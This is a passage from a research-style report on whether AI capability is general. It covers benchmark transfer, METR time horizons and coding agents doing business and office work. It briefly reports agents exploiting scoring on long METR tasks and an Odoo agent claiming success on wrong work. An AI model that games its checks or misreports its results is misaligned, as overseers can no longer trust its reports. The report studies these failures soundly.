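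SWE-bench scores rose by 13 to 33 points. In the 28 other comparisons, scores fell in 18 and rose in 10, and no model improved on all four of the other tests. Scores on Repair, which sounds the most like fixing bugs in SWE-bench, fell for six of the seven models.

Some of the lower scores came from two models, OpenHands LM 32B and SWE-agent-LM-7B, that no longer reliably followed instructions about the form of the answer. Without those two, 11 scores got worse and 9 got better, which looks more like no effect than harm. Method generation also improved for six of the seven models, which the paper's phrase "near-universal failure of cross-task transfer" overlooks. The gains were small and may be chance, since 2.5 points is only nine methods out of 359, but they could also reflect a little transfer.

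The missing harness is a more serious limitation, because the developers had trained these models to search files, run commands and try again, and the Django tasks allowed none of that. A model might have improved at coding as an agent but not at filling in a method in one attempt. That is still a reason to be cautious about a broad claim, because a person who had learned to repair Django could probably do both.

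Shibaev and colleagues then took two base models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and trained each separately on generation, completion and repair. All six resulting models improved on the task they were trained on, by 5 to 23 points. On the other tasks, including LiveCodeBench, scores rose in 5 comparisons and fell in 13. After training on completion, the larger model gained 14.5 points in completion and lost 22.8 in repair.

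All of these models are small by current standards, and their training was narrow. Companies such as OpenAI train on many subjects at once, so the result doesn't show that their models' coding gains are equally narrow. Shibaev and colleagues accept that improvement across many benchmarks, including some outside coding, is better evidence of real progress. But their experiment shows that a model's SWE-bench score can more than quintuple, from 7.0% to 40.2% in one case, while the model barely improves at other work on the same software. Readers can't tell from the score alone whether this has happened.

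### GPT-6 Astra outside software

GPT-6 Astra set records in cybersecurity and mathematics, and some in coding. If one general ability determined performance on every task, its results in other work should have risen too. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, combines benchmarks of coding, science, knowledge and office work into an Intelligence Index. On the version in use when Astra launched, Astra scored 61.2 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 60.9. OpenAI included both figures in its announcement.

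The flat index doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's results, although Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* says it does. An average can stay level while some of its parts reach record highs if others fall. Live Science lists falls in customer service, reasoning over long documents, scientific programming in Python and GDPval-AA (Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval).

Astra's lead over Sol also stayed at 0.3 points for only a day. On September 4, Artificial Analysis replaced some of the benchmarks in the index, which increased the lead to 4 points. The company said it wanted harder and more realistic tasks, and it doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40%. Another revision, version 4.3, had increased the lead to 6 points by September 9. Astra scored 53, tying with Claude Fable 5.1 for first place, and Sol scored 47.

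Part of the new lead comes from software. Version 4.3 introduced Terminal-Bench 4.0 with a weight of 10%. Astra beat Sol on it by 19 points, which is worth almost 2 of the 6 points in the overall lead. The separate results are more informative:

| Test | What the work involves | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Single assignments from 44 occupations | About 45 Elo points lower | |
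| AA-Briefcase | Linked tasks from business projects lasting several weeks | About 90 Elo points higher | |
| AutomationBench-AA | Routine processes across several business applications | 69% | 60% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 31% | 27% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Computer work through typed commands | 59% | 40% |
| DeepSWE, run in Codex | Software engineering | 68% | 72% |

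Elo ratings score head-to-head comparisons. On the usual scale, a 45-point deficit for Astra means that Sol's work would win about 56% of the time, and a 90-point lead means that Astra's would win about 63%. Astra did somewhat worse on one test of office work and better on three, so its lower score on GDPval-AA doesn't show that it is worse at office work in general.

The fall may not reflect ability. Artificial Analysis found that Astra took 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. A model that stops early can produce worse work than it is capable of, though nobody has shown that this caused the fall. Artificial Analysis also rated the presentation of Astra's work on AA-Briefcase below Sol's, even though Astra's analysis had improved.

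Software results were also inconsistent. Artificial Analysis measured a 4-point drop on DeepSWE, where OpenAI had reported a small rise. When two testers disagree about whether a model has improved at coding, a difference of a few points on one coding benchmark is a poor basis for predicting anything else.

The results are consistent with a model that improved at many things, but by very different amounts. This is slight evidence against the strictest version of the single-ability view, which predicts that every score would rise, but it is compatible with a strong general component plus specialized training. One pair of models is too few to decide between these explanations.

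Artificial Analysis gives Astra 57 on its current index, where the median for comparable models is 44. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra previously scored 53, but the benchmarks have changed again, so the two scores don't show that it has improved. In version 5.0.1 of the index, coding has 25% of the weight, and scientific tasks that an agent carries out through typed commands have another 15%. GDPval-AA is no longer included. In November, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher overall than Gemini 4 Carbon had. Only the separate scores can show whether such a gain came from software or from other work.

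## Comparing software with other domains by length of task

Percentages on different benchmarks can't be compared directly, because one benchmark may be harder than another. Astra got 59% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 31% on GDP.pdf, but it may not be better at typed commands than at long documents, since the document questions may be harder. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, puts tasks on a common scale by how long they take a skilled person. An AI's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. A 2-hour horizon refers to the person's working time, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

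### From timing people to a 50% point

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks in software and AI research. One of the shortest, picking out which of four file names belongs to a shell script, takes a person 3 seconds. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes 8 hours.

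METR first paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, which took them 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. METR had no human times for 21 tasks, so it estimated their lengths.

Each agent then attempted every task about eight times. A program marked each attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a scale, the pass mark was roughly human level.

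Finally they fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time:

*p* = *σ*(*β* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the time the task takes people and *h* is the time horizon. The slope, *β*, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With logarithms to base 2, *β* is the effect of doubling a task's length. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is 50%.

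The formula needs a correction for multiple-choice tests, where an agent can be right by luck. The standard one is

*p* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *σ*(*β* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

where *c* is the chance of guessing correctly. It is 0 for open questions and 1/4 for questions with four options. With four options, an agent at its horizon scores 62.5%, because it knows half the answers and guesses a quarter of the rest.

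### A 100-minute horizon and a 2-minute horizon

On METR's software tasks the slope averages about 0.6, so each doubling in task length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. The table applies that slope to two imaginary agents and assumes that neither can succeed by guessing.

| Time the task takes a person | Agent with a 100-minute horizon | Agent with a 2-minute horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 97% | 50% |
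| 50 minutes | 65% | 6% |
| 100 minutes | 50% | 3% |
| 200 minutes | 35% | 2% |
| 800 minutes | 14% | Under 1% |

The curve is shallow, so the first agent still completes one in seven of the tasks eight times as long as its horizon, and it fails a third of those half as long. Its success rate reaches 80% only when tasks are as short as 20 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found the same pattern in real agents, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The formula puts the first agent's 99% horizon at 30 seconds, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to check them.

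The percentages also average over very different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A 50% success rate also doesn't mean that an agent is half as reliable as a person. In the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. METR excluded the failed attempts when calculating task lengths because many had causes that don't apply to an AI, such as not trying. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that counting them would raise the time horizons by 28% to 47%.

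### Nine benchmarks in July 2025

The original tasks came almost entirely from software and AI research, so in July 2025 METR applied the same method to other domains. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons for nine existing benchmarks from published scores alone. Where a benchmark reported only an overall percentage, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that percentage. On METR's own software tasks, this shortcut usually gave horizons within 25% of the full method's.

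Science questions, mathematics and software had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. Visual computer use, in which an agent operates a desktop or a website, had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. These grew at a similar rate, so computer use was about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software took about 20 months to double.

Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of the computer-use gap. The paper introducing OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, reported them in more than 75% of the failures it sampled, often after the agent had made a sound plan. But the gap was about as large on WebArena, where agents could read the structure of a web page instead of looking at a picture of it, so inaccurate clicks can't explain the whole gap.

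The estimates of how long tasks take humans were much rougher than in the software study. For LiveCodeBench, one METR researcher relied on his memory of how long such puzzles took him when he was preparing for job interviews. For the mathematics benchmark MATH, he timed himself on 28 problems. The OSWorld times came from the lengths of recorded demonstrations, and the Tesla times from distances driven at assumed speeds. Errors of this kind could easily change a horizon by a factor of two, but they are unlikely to produce a 40-fold gap.

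### When longer tasks aren't harder

A time horizon only makes sense if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the AI. METR found that this was barely true for answering questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend to 50% would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, which is not a measure of its ability.

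METR's explanation is that a long software task has more steps than a short one, and so more chances to fail, whereas a question about a long film may need no more steps than one about a short clip. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding an effect, METR also ran a small OpenAI model on 3,000 questions whose makers had marked the relevant parts of each video. The length of those parts also made almost no difference to the model's performance. People can also skip through a video, so its running time is a poor guide to how long they take to answer a question about it.

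On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of real freelance programming jobs with the fees that clients paid, whether OpenAI's o1 succeeded also had no significant relation to the fee. This surprised METR because the work resembles other software benchmarks where length does predict difficulty. METR drops a benchmark from its main comparison if more than half the models have a slope below 0.25. A plain percentage is more informative in such cases.

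Even in software, difficulty rises unevenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An agent whose horizon starts at 2 minutes, roughly where computer use started, might double it several times quickly and then slow down if its tasks follow the same pattern.

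### Software and computer use in late 2026

Software horizons have grown much longer since that comparison. In January 2026, METR expanded its task set to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 models, including the first three in the table. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

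| Model | METR first listed it | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | Probably 16 hours or more | Beyond the reliable range |

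The later figures are weak because METR needs tasks that the agent fails to locate a 50% point, and it had few left. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. Metavert adds that when METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate because the agent had exploited the scoring.

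The measured horizons also depend considerably on the choice of tasks. The January revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, mainly because of changes to the tasks and random variation between runs. In March, METR (2026) estimated that the choice of tasks often makes horizons uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Growth rates are more stable. When ErnestScribbler varied the treatment of human times in several ways, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

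On November 20, 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added some tasks that are far longer than the old ones and others that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

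It isn't clear whether computer use has caught up with software. METR's estimates for computer use end in March 2025, and later benchmark percentages can't be converted into horizons unless somebody has timed people on the same tasks. If computer use had a 2-minute horizon in March 2025 and kept doubling every four months, it would have reached about an hour by November 2026, when software had been past 16 hours for at least half a year. To close the gap, computer use would have had to improve much faster than software did. That is possible, especially if better clicking removed most of the failures, but confirming it would require new measurements.

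### Benchmark tasks and ordinary work

METR measures its time horizons mostly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. It therefore cautions that an AI with a 2-hour horizon cannot necessarily do every intellectual task that takes a person two hours, and that an 8-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate every job. Most jobs involve other people and have results that no program can score, and METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

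The people METR timed were also new to each project, like a contractor or someone in their first week. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to make a few real repairs to METR's own software. The agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted. A five-hour task on METR's scale might take an experienced employee less than an hour.

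In the July 2025 comparison, METR warned that all benchmarks are probably easier than real work in the same field, because tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to train on. It also noted that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that their key skills are mostly missing from the benchmarks it used. Making software tasks longer would not test those missing skills.

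In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further and argues that the measure shows hardly anything of substance. Part of the argument rests on METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. For example, few of the tasks penalize mistakes, and none involve working with or against other agents. These differences are good reasons not to read the horizon as a forecast of automation, but weaker reasons to ignore the trend, since Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in their set but improved on them at a similar rate.

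Data from inside AI companies now allow a rough comparison with real work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents finish research assignments without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A logistic curve through the two October figures crosses 50% at a little over two hours, and the March figures give about 50 minutes. A curve through two points is crude, but the implied doubling time is about five months, close to the roughly four months that METR finds on its own tasks. The two-hour horizon is much shorter than the 16 hours or more that METR had measured by May.

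Results are worse at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 9 minutes for work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. Forecasts based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times higher. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than those forecasts between June and October. However, those multiples compare real work with an extrapolation rather than a measured horizon. The estimates of human time may also assume staff who know the project, and the difference between them and contractors could account for much of the gap.

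Between August and October, OpenAI's agents completed 69% of communication assignments, 58% of analytical ones and 43% of those that involved building research infrastructure. Their lowest completion rate was 25%, for writing software to run models for users. These results don't fit a simple contrast between strong performance in software and weak performance elsewhere. However, the communication assignments may have been shorter, so the percentages don't establish that agents communicate better than they program.

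### What similar growth rates say about generality

The 2025 comparison is evidence against the idea that AI was improving only at code. Performance on science questions, mathematics and computer use was improving about as fast, although computer use started from a much lower level. But a growth rate doesn't show how capable an agent is at a given time. An agent with a 100-minute horizon in software and a 2-minute horizon in computer use would fail 97% of the 100-minute computer tasks, however fast both horizons were growing.

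If task lengths in software and computer use both doubled every four months, those in software would stay 50 times as long. Computer use would reach any given length about 23 months after software. But the difference between them would grow from 98 minutes to more than 52 hours after five doublings.

An equal number of doublings also doesn't mean equal improvement. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has steps of constant size like a thermometer's. Fithian's flat stretch is an example. Task length could double at the same rate in two domains even if the doublings were easier to achieve in one of them, and later they could become easier in the other.

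METR's lines also describe the AI industry, while a claim of general capability is about one system. Each line follows whichever system held the record on that benchmark, and Tesla's driving software is a different system from the language models that answer science questions. METR mentions researcher Tamay Besiroglu's suggestion that chess engines plausibly have time horizons of years. Such an engine, though as narrow as Deep Blue, would score higher on this measure than every language model in the table above.

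Even if one system improved in parallel across domains, either of Epoch AI's explanations could account for it: a single ability or separate work on each domain. The choice of domains is also biased, since people tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. Computer use was the only domain with short horizons for which METR had enough data, and METR said it didn't know whether other domains with short horizons would catch up or stagnate. Epoch AI likewise warned in a later analysis that the acceleration it found in AI progress might not extend to work that is hard to check.

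Time horizons would be better evidence of generality if a tester ran one agent, with the same model and harness, on tasks from several unrelated domains and timed people on the same tasks. The tester would report each domain's slope along with its horizon to show where length predicts difficulty. A short horizon in any domain would then be a weakness of that agent, and its developer could not dismiss it by pointing to the growth rate.

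## Using coding agents for work other than programming

Short time horizons in other domains would matter less if a coding agent could do much of the work in those domains by writing programs. An agent that is poor at operating a website could still correct 500 supplier records with one short script. On this view, code is a general means of action, and a strong coding agent is nearly a general agent. Several groups published results in 2026 that help test this view.

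### Ordering an iPad without an ordering tool

A coding agent can write its own tools, which helps when the ready-made ones can't do the task. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) asked several agents to order an iPad Pro through a company's online catalog. An agent with a fixed set of ready-made tools found the iPad but had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket and failed the task. A coding agent made formatting errors and tried wrong web addresses, but it kept adjusting its commands until the order went through.

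Coding agents can also save what they learn for later tasks. In the same study, agents that kept notes recorded which field names a platform accepted and which commands had failed. The notes raised success rates by 1.6 to 5.3 percentage points, with the largest gain on the least familiar platform.

People already use coding agents for more than programming. Ivanov and colleagues mention preparing taxes, creating content and managing personal notes and records. Anthropic has renamed its kit for building on Claude Code the "Agent SDK". *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers and contractors, found that the number of people using Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among non-developers. In January, OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff did almost none of their AI work in Codex. By June, Codex produced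 more than 90% of the AI output in almost every department.

OpenAI is an unusual workplace because its employees have unlimited AI use and training sessions on Codex. At other organizations, Codex produced 26.8% of the average engineer's AI output but only 1.9% of the average legal worker's. The most common tasks in every group were still tied to software. The study measured what people asked for and how much text they got back, so it can't show whether the work, such as a tax return, was correct.

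### Code in the training data

Ivanov and colleagues support the case for coding agents with two older findings. One is that training on code improves reasoning about other things. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) reported this in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, after training models of 470 million and 2.8 billion parameters on different mixtures of text and code. The best approach was to start with equal amounts of each and then switch to mostly text. Compared with training on text alone, this raised scores on language reasoning by 8.2% and on general knowledge by about 4%. These are relative gains, so a language reasoning score of 50% would become about 54%.

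Scores on programming tasks rose steadily with the share of code, but more code improved reasoning and knowledge only within a limited range.

*How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024) reports more mixed results with models of 374 million parameters. Some experiments replaced part of the text with code, and others added code while keeping the amount of text the same. Larger shares of code improved arithmetic and the translation of sentences into formal notation, but could harm performance on tasks about grammar and factual knowledge. The order of training may explain part of the disagreement with Aryabumi and colleagues, whose best models finished on mostly text, while Petty and colleagues mixed code and text throughout.

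All of these models are tiny by current standards. The experiments also concern what a model reads in training rather than how well it programs afterward, so they don't show that making a model a better programmer improves its other work. Shibaev and colleagues found little transfer even between different coding tasks.

### Python or ready-made tools

The other older finding comes from *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which compared three ways for a model to give its instructions. In the first, called CodeAct, the model writes Python. The other two use fixed formats, either JSON (a standard way of laying out data) or text in a prescribed form. A model that has to check 20 flight prices makes 20 separate requests in a fixed format, but in Python it can write one loop that makes all 20 and keeps the lowest price.

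The test had 82 tasks in areas such as web browsing, finance and travel planning, and most required several tools. Python was the best format for 12 of the 17 models, counting ties. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4, succeeded at 74.4% of the tasks with Python, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. The gain is about 20 percentage points for that one model, not the 20% higher success rate that Ivanov and colleagues cite.

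When a task needed only one tool, Python was the best format for just 8 of the 17 models. The same version of GPT-4 scored 82.7% with JSON and 76.7% with Python. The advantage on the longer tasks therefore probably came more from being able to combine steps than from the models' familiarity with code.

In more recent work, no format was always best. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) gave six models the same actions either as typed commands or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of describing ready-made tools to a model. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B scored 56.7% with commands and 20.1% with MCP on simulated household tasks, but 59.5% with commands and 64.4% with MCP on a shopping website. The models couldn't write their own programs in either form, so these differences come only from how the actions were presented.

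Bechard and colleagues at ServiceNow, a business software company, tested the complete argument on 729 tasks across three business platforms, one of them ServiceNow's own. One agent used ready-made MCP tools, another operated the platforms through a web browser, and a third wrote commands and scripts in a terminal.

| Model | Ready-made tools | Browser | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% | 72.2% | 72.7% |
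| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% | 79.9% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 38.8% | 73.4% | 73.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 68.9% | 77.5% |

The terminal agents did far better than the agents with ready-made tools and about as well as the browser agents, at a lower cost. Depending on the model, a terminal agent cost 9 cents to $1.22 per task, compared with 43 cents to $3.97 for a browser agent. The researchers had adapted most of the tasks from tests designed for browser agents, so the choice of tasks is unlikely to have favored the terminal agents.

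But access to all of a platform's functions seems to matter more than having a programming language. When Bechard and colleagues replaced the ready-made tools with one general tool that could call any of those functions, the gap nearly closed. The tasks were also simple, and most needed only a few calls to one platform. The results support the claim that coding agents can handle routine administration on platforms that programs can control, but claims about harder work need separate evidence.

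### The feedback objection

The opposing argument is that programming suits AI agents unusually well. Tests give quick, clear results. Haldar points out in *Coding Agents Are Outliers* that programmers have also published how they test, review and debug their work, so a model can learn the whole job from public text. And the people who build the models are programmers, so they quickly notice when a model codes badly. In most other fields, much of what experts know isn't written down, and results come late. A marketing campaign may take months to show results, and a client may not learn whether legal advice was good until the case ends.

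Brooker (2026) expects that, in the long run, tasks that provide effective feedback will be easy for coding agents and others will be hard. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on a similar limit in training, where a model can practice only tasks that its developer can restart, repeat efficiently and score automatically.

These explanations suggest different remedies. Suppose an agent keeps approving orders that lose money. If the cause is that it gets no error messages while working, the company can add a check that rejects such orders, and the agent should improve at once. If the agent has never practiced this kind of decision, the check will help less, and the developer may have to train the model further. Neither remedy works where experts can't say what makes a decision good, because nobody can write the check or the reward used in training.

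The objection is a weak argument against transfer from software to bookkeeping and a stronger one against transfer to marketing or law. Bookkeeping has its own checks, since the accounts must balance, and even in software a badly designed program can pass its tests and cause trouble years later.

Even clear feedback can be wrong. Some of the ServiceNow tasks required an administrator to act as another user, which a browser agent could do in two clicks. When the terminal agent requested the switch, the platform returned the standard code for success, but the switch never took effect, and the agent failed all of these tasks.

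### Seventy chairs and two deadlines

Ivanov and colleagues looked for failures of this kind in Odoo, a system that companies use to manage sales, stock, manufacturing, purchasing and staff in one database. They set up a fictional company in it, with products, suppliers, price lists, parts lists and delivery times.

The agent had a single tool, a bash shell for running commands and scripts. It had a database login, a folder for temporary files and brief examples of five of Odoo's data types, but no full manual, so it had to explore the rest of the system itself. It ran with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both at their highest reasoning settings.

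In one task, a customer needs 40 office chairs within 7 days and has a budget of $12,000. A second customer needs 30 within 10 days and has $9,000. The agent must keep a gross margin of at least 25%, minimize procurement costs and leave list prices unchanged. Both budgets come to $300 a chair, so even if the customers spend their full budgets, each chair can cost the company no more than $225. The orders also affect each other. For example, if the chairs in stock go to the customer who can wait longer, the company may have to pay more for parts that arrive in time for the other.

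The agent had to enter its solution in Odoo as confirmed sales, manufacturing and purchase orders. A program then compared the database with the correct result on four dimensions:

- Constraint resolution: does the result respect every limit in the instructions and the company's data?
- Resource optimization: is it the best available solution, such as the cheapest way to fill the orders?
- Traceability: are the records linked correctly, so that each purchase points to the sale it serves?
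- Policy adherence: did the agent follow the company's written rules?

In a first trial of ten easy scenarios, such as creating an invoice or choosing the cheapest supplier, the agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80%. The researchers then tested both models on 20 scenarios of increasing difficulty. The more complex ones involved five or more decisions and at least as many constraints.

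The agent did much worse as the number of constraints grew. In scenarios of medium difficulty, it often found a workable plan that cost more than necessary. In the hardest ones, it stopped meeting the constraints and its record-keeping got worse. GPT-5's business plans were at least as good as Claude's, but it made more mistakes in its calls to Odoo and scored lower on every dimension. A low score on this test can therefore reflect weak programming as well as weak business judgment.

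One policy required the agent to order only from American vendors. Odoo stores each vendor's country, but the agent filtered vendors by words in their names, including "American", "Northern" and "Catalyst". This filter would accept a Canadian company called Northern Timber and reject an Ohio company called Lakeside Metals. The code ran without errors and returned a believable list, so nothing prompted the agent to check the results.

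In another scenario, the agent had to scrap water-damaged circuit boards. It assumed that such boards must be in a fridge, searched for a fridge that didn't exist and concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away. In a third, it split up an employee's vacation although the rules required consecutive days. It almost always reported success, whether its work was right or wrong.

Ivanov and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to uneven feedback. Odoo rejects a misspelled field name but accepts an order that breaks company policy. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the agent handled the easy scenarios well even though they gave no warnings about policy either. The number of decisions the agent has to weigh together must also matter. A direct test would have the checking program report broken rules while the agent was still working. If the agent then corrected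 its mistakes, missing feedback would be the main problem.

The study is too small to show how often such failures happen, since each of its 20 scenarios counts for 5% of the result. The researchers also didn't measure people on the same tasks, though they note that many of the harder ones would be difficult for a person without a computer to do the calculations. Some of the breakdown may therefore come from the difficulty of the tasks rather than a failure of transfer. Both models date from 2025, and GPT-6 Astra's result on AutomationBench-AA suggests that newer ones can do more.

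### Code that runs 99% of the time

A larger study, *Mind the Gap* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026), found a similar gap between code that runs and work that is correct. It used 200 Word, Excel and PowerPoint tasks from a Chinese national computer skills exam, and a program checked 7,118 details of the finished files.

| System | Code ran without error | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one attempt | 56.8% | 36.2% |
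| Claude Opus 4.7, one attempt | 61.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 99.0% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 98.0% | 53.0% |

When the models ran as agents, they could try again after an error, and crashes nearly disappeared, but they still lost a third to a half of the points. The feedback objection predicts this pattern, because an agent gets an error message when its script crashes but not when it picks the wrong shade of blue. The agents also had more tools than the models had in single attempts, so the improvement can't all be attributed to feedback.

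The remaining mistakes differed from those in Odoo. The researchers estimated that about 90% of the credit Codex lost was due to choosing a wrong setting for the right operation, such as an incorrect color value or chart layout. Only about 2% was due to skipping or misunderstanding steps. They warn that their labeling may overcount wrong settings. They also suggest that code itself is part of the difficulty, because a person can pick a style from a gallery in two or three clicks, while a program needs the style's exact internal name, which the instructions don't give.

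Repeated attempts could also make results worse. Codex scored lower than GPT-5.5's single attempt on 23 of the 200 tasks, sometimes because it had spoiled a document that was already correct. Solutions that exam candidates had shared online averaged 95.5%, but this isn't a human baseline because those candidates chose to post their answers.

Whether agents do better by writing code or by operating the screen depends on the office task. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) found that writing code could be more reliable on long tasks with strict checks of the finished files. On the office tasks in OSWorld, however, an agent that only used the screen scored 68.9%, compared with 55.6% for one that only wrote code and 77.6% for one that could do both.

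### Asking a coding assistant to design an evaluation

A task can consist of writing code and still depend mostly on other knowledge. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), Zhou, Woo and colleagues at Amazon Web Services asked coding assistants to build evaluations for 20 AI agents, including a travel assistant and a system for processing medical documents. For each agent, the coding assistant had to decide what counted as good performance and then write a program to measure it.

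Without special guidance, the assistants' evaluations ran successfully only 30% of the time. Most of the failures came from calls to outdated versions of software libraries, which is an ordinary programming problem, so the 30% figure is limited evidence about how well the assistants' skills transfer to work other than programming.

The evaluations had a worse fault, closer to the American vendors filter. The assistants often planned sensible criteria for judging an agent's answers, then wrote code that only counted keywords. They also produced more than 12 measures per agent, many of them about speed or the amount of text, although the evaluations were meant to test whether the agent had done its job.

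The researchers then gave an assistant written procedures, code templates and up-to-date documentation. The share of evaluations that ran and gave meaningful results on the first try rose from 17.5% to 65%, then fell to 30% when they removed this material. The assistant could evidently use expert knowledge when given it. But if experts must write such instructions for every new field, the result is weak evidence that the system can handle work nobody prepared it for.

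### One set of models in five agents

The Odoo study tested one kind of agent, so it can't show whether another kind would have done better. *General Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared several kinds by running five agents with each of five models on six benchmarks, which covered software engineering, customer service, deep research and personal assistance. Some agents called ready-made tools, some used MCP, and others wrote code or worked from a command line. None were customized for a particular domain.

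The agents could work in every domain. Changing the agent moved a model's results by up to 12 percentage points, but the choice of model mattered more. A version of *General Agent Evaluation* with three models found that the model accounted for 85 times as much of the variance in scores as the agent did. Because variance uses squared differences, the typical difference between models was about nine times the typical difference between agents (√85 ≈ 9.2). In that version, the general agents also matched or beat the best published scores of specialized systems on more than half of the benchmarks.

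The 85-fold figure depends on which models and agents the researchers chose. Adding one very weak model would raise it without making agent design any less important. An average over all models can also hide large effects on individual ones. An agent design that raises one model's score by 10 points and lowers another's by 10 has no effect on average, but it matters to anyone judging either model. This was clearest in the open-weight models, whose trained networks anyone can download. They consistently did badly with particular agents or on particular benchmarks, which is one reason to test complete agents.

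Bechard and colleagues found a much larger difference, 35 to 40 points, between agents that used the same model. The ready-made tools couldn't perform many of the tasks. Both results are consistent with the model mattering most once an agent has access to everything it needs. Writing code is one way to get that access, but *General Agent Evaluation* gives no sign that it makes a weak model general.

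Most benchmarks also supply only the tools that fit the task, so the model can infer what kind of work to expect. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) removed this clue in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*. Their benchmark, General AgentBench, draws 496 tasks from seven existing benchmarks of search, coding, reasoning and tool use. They ran ten models on the tasks twice, first with the usual tools for each domain and then with the tools for all domains combined.

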